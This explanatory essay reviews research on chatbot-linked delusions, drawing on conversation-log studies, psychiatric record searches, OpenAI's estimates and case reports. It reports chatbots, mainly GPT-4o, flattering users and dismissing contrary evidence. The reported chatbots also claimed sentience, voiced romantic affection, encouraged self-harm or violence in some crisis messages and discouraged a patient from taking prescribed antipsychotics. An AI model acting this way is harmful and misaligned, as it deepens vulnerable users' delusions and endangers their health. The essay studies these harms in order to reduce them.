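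Moore and colleagues report in one part of their paper that more than 70% of chatbot messages showed some sign of sycophancy, and in another that more than 80% did. Both figures include ordinary encouragement and replies that merely restated the user's point, which are not sycophancy in the strict sense. Open dismissal of contrary evidence was much rarer, at 2.7%. In one case, a user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from friends that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they had discovered a secret and were in danger because of it.

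Affection and claims of sentience tended to occur together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would express it within the next three messages were 7.4 times the overall average, and the odds that it would claim or hint at sentience were 3.9 times the average. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, the odds of a claim of sentience were 2.3 times the average. These averages cover all 19 people, so part of each difference arises because some had romantic conversations and others didn't. Users were less likely than average to endorse a delusion just after expressing romantic interest.

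Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot had claimed or hinted at sentience. This may mean only that affection is more common in long conversations, because Moore and colleagues compared messages at the same relative position. The halfway point of a 1,000-message conversation, for example, has more messages after it than the halfway point of a 20-message one. The researchers accept that affection could be either a cause or a consequence of heavy use.

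The chatbot responded inconsistently to people in crisis. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%. The researchers also confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed thoughts of violence towards others. The chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of these cases and discouraged violence in only 17%. One of the 19 users died by suicide. Few people account for these percentages, since only three users sent five or more of the messages about suicide or self-harm, and only two sent five or more of those about violence.

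As in the analysis by Mehta and colleagues, the main limit is that there are no logs from people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. If GPT-4o also praised those people in 65% of its messages, praise alone could not explain why some users developed delusions. The logs show what happened in these conversations, but not how often chatbot use ends in delusions or which people are most at risk.

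### How a long conversation changes the replies

By the thousandth message, most of the model's input is the conversation itself, and the developer's standing instructions are a tiny part. If the conversation has built up a character who is becoming conscious, the model will most likely continue as that character.

This can begin innocently. One of the 19 users wrote a screenplay with the chatbot, grew attached to a character, had the chatbot play that character, and developed romantic feelings after it produced love letters. Starting a new conversation would normally end such a role, but users found ways to preserve it. One asked for a text describing the chatbot's personality, pasted it into many later conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot then described the result as "emergent behavior". Stored memory can also help preserve a role without any effort from the user.

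Mehta and colleagues measured how long these influences lasted. When the influence of the chatbot's own earlier delusional messages rose, the rise tended to remain detectable for 17 of its messages. A rise in the influence of the user's messages on the chatbot tended to remain detectable for only four. Most existing tests check only whether a chatbot avoids a bad reply, so they recommend also testing whether it can recover after one.

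Augustin and colleagues propose that delusions grow when a chatbot is sycophantic and also adapts to the user in two ways. It picks up the user's vocabulary and sentence patterns (linguistic alignment), and it builds new material from the user's ideas and history (which they call hyperpersonalised generation). In one case reported in the press, a man asked ChatGPT to check a restaurant receipt for hidden messages. Sycophancy alone would have led it to agree that the receipt looked suspicious, but ChatGPT also reported finding references to his mother, his former girlfriend and intelligence agencies.

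Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,319 ordinary conversations with GPT-4o, in which the chatbot adapted its language strongly to the user's first message, while users moved gradually towards the chatbot's way of writing. The chatbot's mirroring was strongest at the start, so it can't by itself explain beliefs that grow over weeks, though it may help people feel understood early on. Another study they cite found that irrelevant details in a prompt can influence replies. When researchers wrote that a man liked yellow and asked GPT-4o to complete a sentence about his job, it wrote that he was a school bus driver. Someone looking for hidden connections could easily think such a link was meaningful.

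There is also some evidence that personalisation increases sycophancy, including the experiment in which Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a user profile to each message. Research cited by Augustin and colleagues suggests that chatbots become more sycophantic when users state a belief with more certainty and in the first person. If so, users who became surer of a belief would receive more agreement, which would be one half of a feedback loop.

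Nobody has tested whether the three tendencies together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. An experiment would need eight versions of a chatbot, one for each combination of high and low sycophancy, mirroring and personalisation. Augustin and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis for such tests.

### Deciding on little evidence

People with psychosis lose touch with reality, often through delusions or hallucinations. They also tend to decide on little evidence, which psychologists call "jumping to conclusions" and study with coloured beads. One jar contains 60 red beads and 40 blue ones, and another contains the reverse. The experimenter draws beads from one hidden jar, returning each bead after showing it, and the participant can see as many beads as they like before saying which jar it is. People with delusions often decide after only one or two. After two red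 beads in a row, the odds are 2.25 to 1 (1.5 × 1.5) that the jar is the mostly red one, a probability of 69%. Someone who decides at that point will be wrong nearly a third of the time.

An agreeable chatbot could make this habit more harmful. Suppose a man thinks his neighbours are watching him. To use invented numbers, any acquaintance he asks has a 50% chance of agreeing, while a chatbot has a 90% chance.

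| Opinions heard before deciding | Chance of hearing at least one doubt from acquaintances | Chance of hearing at least one doubt from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 75% | 19% |
| Ten | 99.9% | 65% |

The hasty man loses 56 points when the chatbot replaces his acquaintances, and a more patient man loses 35. This would be an example of moderation, because the size of the loss depends on the man's patience. The calculation understates the loss because it treats each reply as independent, while in a real conversation one agreeing reply makes the next more likely.

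No published experiment has compared how hasty and patient people respond to agreeable and neutral chatbots. Augustin and colleagues caution that jumping to conclusions may matter mainly in people who already have a psychotic illness. For someone like Brooks, ordinary confirmation bias and the influence of a trusted source may be better explanations.

### Patients who mentioned a chatbot

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. His group later searched the clinical notes of a large psychiatric service and, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues, found 38 patients with documented harm from chatbot use, most commonly delusions, suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The search could find only what patients had mentioned and clinicians had written down, so it probably missed cases. It also relied on clinicians' impressions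 that a chatbot had done harm, which may be wrong.

In a larger American study published in October 2026, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched health records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Of 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, 28 had psychosis that the researchers linked with chatbot use, which is 0.013%, or about one patient in 7,700 (Psychiatric News, *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026).

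Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. A report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), also describes a third group, who used chatbots for neutral purposes such as looking up recipes.

| Group | Patients | In a first episode of psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis linked with chatbot use | 28 | 61% |
| Delusions about AI, no documented chatbot use | 28 | 29% |
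| Neutral chatbot use | 17 | 18% |

The researchers also classified the chatbot's part in each of the 28 cases. In 18 it was an "amplifier" that worsened existing symptoms, in six it was the object of the delusion, in only three it was a "catalyst" for new symptoms in someone previously well, and in one it was a "co-author" of a harmful story. Most of the people in a first episode therefore seem to have had symptoms before the chatbot made them worse. The 61% doesn't mean that chatbots caused these first episodes, or that 61% of people in a first episode had trouble with a chatbot.

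Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that early psychosis is confusing and leaves people "hungry for answers". Someone who noticed last week that strangers seem to be sending signals lacks the diagnosis, doctor and explanation for odd experiences that a person with the same illness for ten years may already have. A chatbot will discuss the signals with them at any hour.

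That may plausibly explain why early psychosis would be a vulnerable time, but the comparison is weak. The 18% in the neutral group is three people. First episodes usually occur in early adulthood, when people tend to use chatbots more, and doctors may ask more questions about daily life when an illness is new. The records come from a single centre, and nobody has clinically validated the rating system. The study did not compare chatbots, so it can't show that a sycophantic one does more harm in early psychosis than later.

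The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. About 23 of the study's roughly 40 months followed that release, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. The excess is suggestive, but chatbot use was growing quickly during those months and clinicians were becoming more alert to the problem. ChatGPT was named in the records of only 54% of the cases.

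### Half a million users with signs of psychosis or mania

OpenAI's own estimate suggests the problem may be far larger. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania (a state of extreme energy, elation or irritability with little need for sleep). With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people.

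OpenAI counted signs in messages, which doesn't show what caused them. Some people who were already ill will write to ChatGPT while unwell. OpenAI also relied on an automated analysis, and when a condition is this rare, even a very accurate detector can produce many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in 2,000 unaffected users, that alone would add about 400,000 people to the count. It could also miss people whose delusions sound reasonable in writing.

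The Vanderbilt figure is lower partly because it counts something narrower. A patient was counted only if they reached psychiatric care and mentioned a chatbot, a clinician wrote this down, and the researchers judged that the chatbot was involved in the psychosis. Neither number measures the rate at which chatbots cause or worsen delusions.

### A manic episode with several possible causes

Individual case reports contain details that large searches leave out. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who came to a London emergency department after a week of strange behaviour. It had started after he took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. He had slept about five hours in six nights and believed his brain had been rewired and perfected.

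He had also been talking to GPT-4o at length, and gave the doctors a transcript. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, one of its replies was "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." When he asked what mania was, the chatbot said that mania usually involves a loss of insight, and treated his question as a sign of strength. By that reasoning, people who are worried enough to ask whether they are manic can take their own worry as evidence that they aren't.

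Only some of GPT-4o's replies in the transcript were sycophantic. It advised him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan and not to publish a two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it also suggested ways to promote his revelations, and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug and gave the chatbot's advice as a reason.

Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of the episode and that any contribution from the chatbot is speculative. His refusal of treatment is the clearest sign that the chatbot may have affected what happened next, but even this is uncertain. He accepted olanzapine once he was in hospital, then refused it again at a second hospital while a care plan restricted his chatbot use. He recovered after abstaining from drugs, sleeping properly and receiving medication and therapy, so nobody can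 say how much restricting his ChatGPT use helped.

The patient later wrote that he had trusted the chatbot because it had been reliable at home and at work for years. As the conversation went on, he felt attached to it and began to ignore his family, friends and doctors. He also tried the same prompt on a different language model, which suggested that he see a healthcare professional. Brooks had a similar experience with Gemini. In both cases the second chatbot had different training and no earlier conversation with the user, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

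*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports the case of a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had worked on large language models (López González, *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*), so technical knowledge did not protect her. She had also been short of sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant. She recovered, but relapsed after she had stopped taking her antipsychotic medication and gone back to the chatbot. Stopping the medication could explain the relapse on its own, so this is weaker evidence that the chatbot was a cause than a relapse on renewed exposure would normally be.

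### If the illness came first

All these cases also fit the rival explanation to the feedback loop, that people become ill for the usual reasons and the chatbot only supplies the content of their delusions. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have built the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century. A paper from 1919 described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. At Vanderbilt, as many patients had delusions about AI with no documented chatbot use as had psychosis linked with chatbot use. AI evidently supplies material for delusions even in patients who may never have talked to a chatbot.

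Heavy chatbot use may also be a symptom. Someone becoming manic sleeps little, has a rush of ideas and wears out the people around them. Someone becoming psychotic may withdraw from friends and search for hidden meanings. Either could spend whole nights with a chatbot, and the log would show heavy use followed by obvious delusions, even if the illness had caused both. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it plausible that illness leads to heavy use, and also that the two influence each other.

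Many chatbot users would develop psychosis even if chatbots had no effect. A typical estimate is that about 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, 200,000 of 800 million users would do so every year, and many of them would have long, strange conversations with chatbots.

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients when he began reading about such cases, but it never came. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he warns that press reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia or other medical facts. When a chatbot does seem to have set off new symptoms, he often finds that the person has stayed up all night and withdrawn from other people, which can trigger psychosis in someone genetically predisposed to it. This is a strong argument against blaming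 chatbots for every case, though one psychiatrist's clinic could easily miss an effect as rare as one patient in 7,700.

The argument is weaker as a reason to think chatbots are harmless, because it concerns how an illness starts, and a chatbot could still make an existing illness worse. Mild delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population. Mehta and colleagues note that whether such ideas are a clinical problem depends mainly on how much someone thinks about them, how firmly the person believes them and how much distress they cause. A chatbot that discusses an idea for hours and keeps endorsing it could lead someone who already had the idea to think about it more and believe it more firmly.

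Torous also says he can convince a patient that the television isn't talking to them, because television is one-way, whereas a chatbot really does reply. A chatbot can also comment on the treatment, as GPT-4o did on olanzapine. A delusion about a radio might lead someone to distrust their doctor, but the radio wouldn't give them reasons to refuse the specific drug prescribed that day.

In the Vanderbilt classification, worsening was six times as common as new onset, which supports this more limited claim. But the classification relies on judgements from clinical notes, and some of those patients might have got worse anyway. Augustin and colleagues conclude that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

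### Separating the two explanations

An experiment could try to make chatbots safer for people already at risk, instead of provoking delusions. Researchers could recruit people in early psychosis who already use a chatbot heavily and have regular contact with a clinic. Half would continue with their usual chatbot. The others would get a version of the same model that doesn't endorse delusional ideas, carries nothing over from earlier conversations and, late at night, suggests that the user stop. Every week, the researchers would record how firmly people held their beliefs, how much time they spent thinking about them, how they slept and whether they took drugs.

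The two explanations predict different results. If the chatbot only supplies the content of delusions, people with the safer version should have delusions about other things that are just as strong and lasting. If it worsens the illness, their delusional conviction should fade sooner and fewer of them should relapse. Random assignment would mean that an inherited risk or a habit of staying up late could not explain a difference between the groups. A third group, using the usual chatbot for limited hours, would help show whether the replies or the lost sleep caused the harm.

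Such a trial is feasible. If 30% of patients relapsed within a year with the usual chatbot and 20% with the safer one, the trial would need about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

It would not show whether chatbots cause psychosis in people who were well, which is much harder to study. At a rate of 25 new cases per 100,000 people a year, researchers who followed 100,000 healthy users for a year would see too few cases to compare one kind of chatbot with another. They would need records from millions of people, including any symptoms from before heavy use began. A sudden change that users did not choose, such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 or the model's removal in February 2026, could then serve as a rough experiment. If new cases rose or fell among ChatGPT users at those dates but not among users of other chatbots, illness alone would not explain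 the change well. Only the companies know who used which model on which day, so they would have to share that information with independent researchers, as Moore and colleagues ask them to do with reports of harm.
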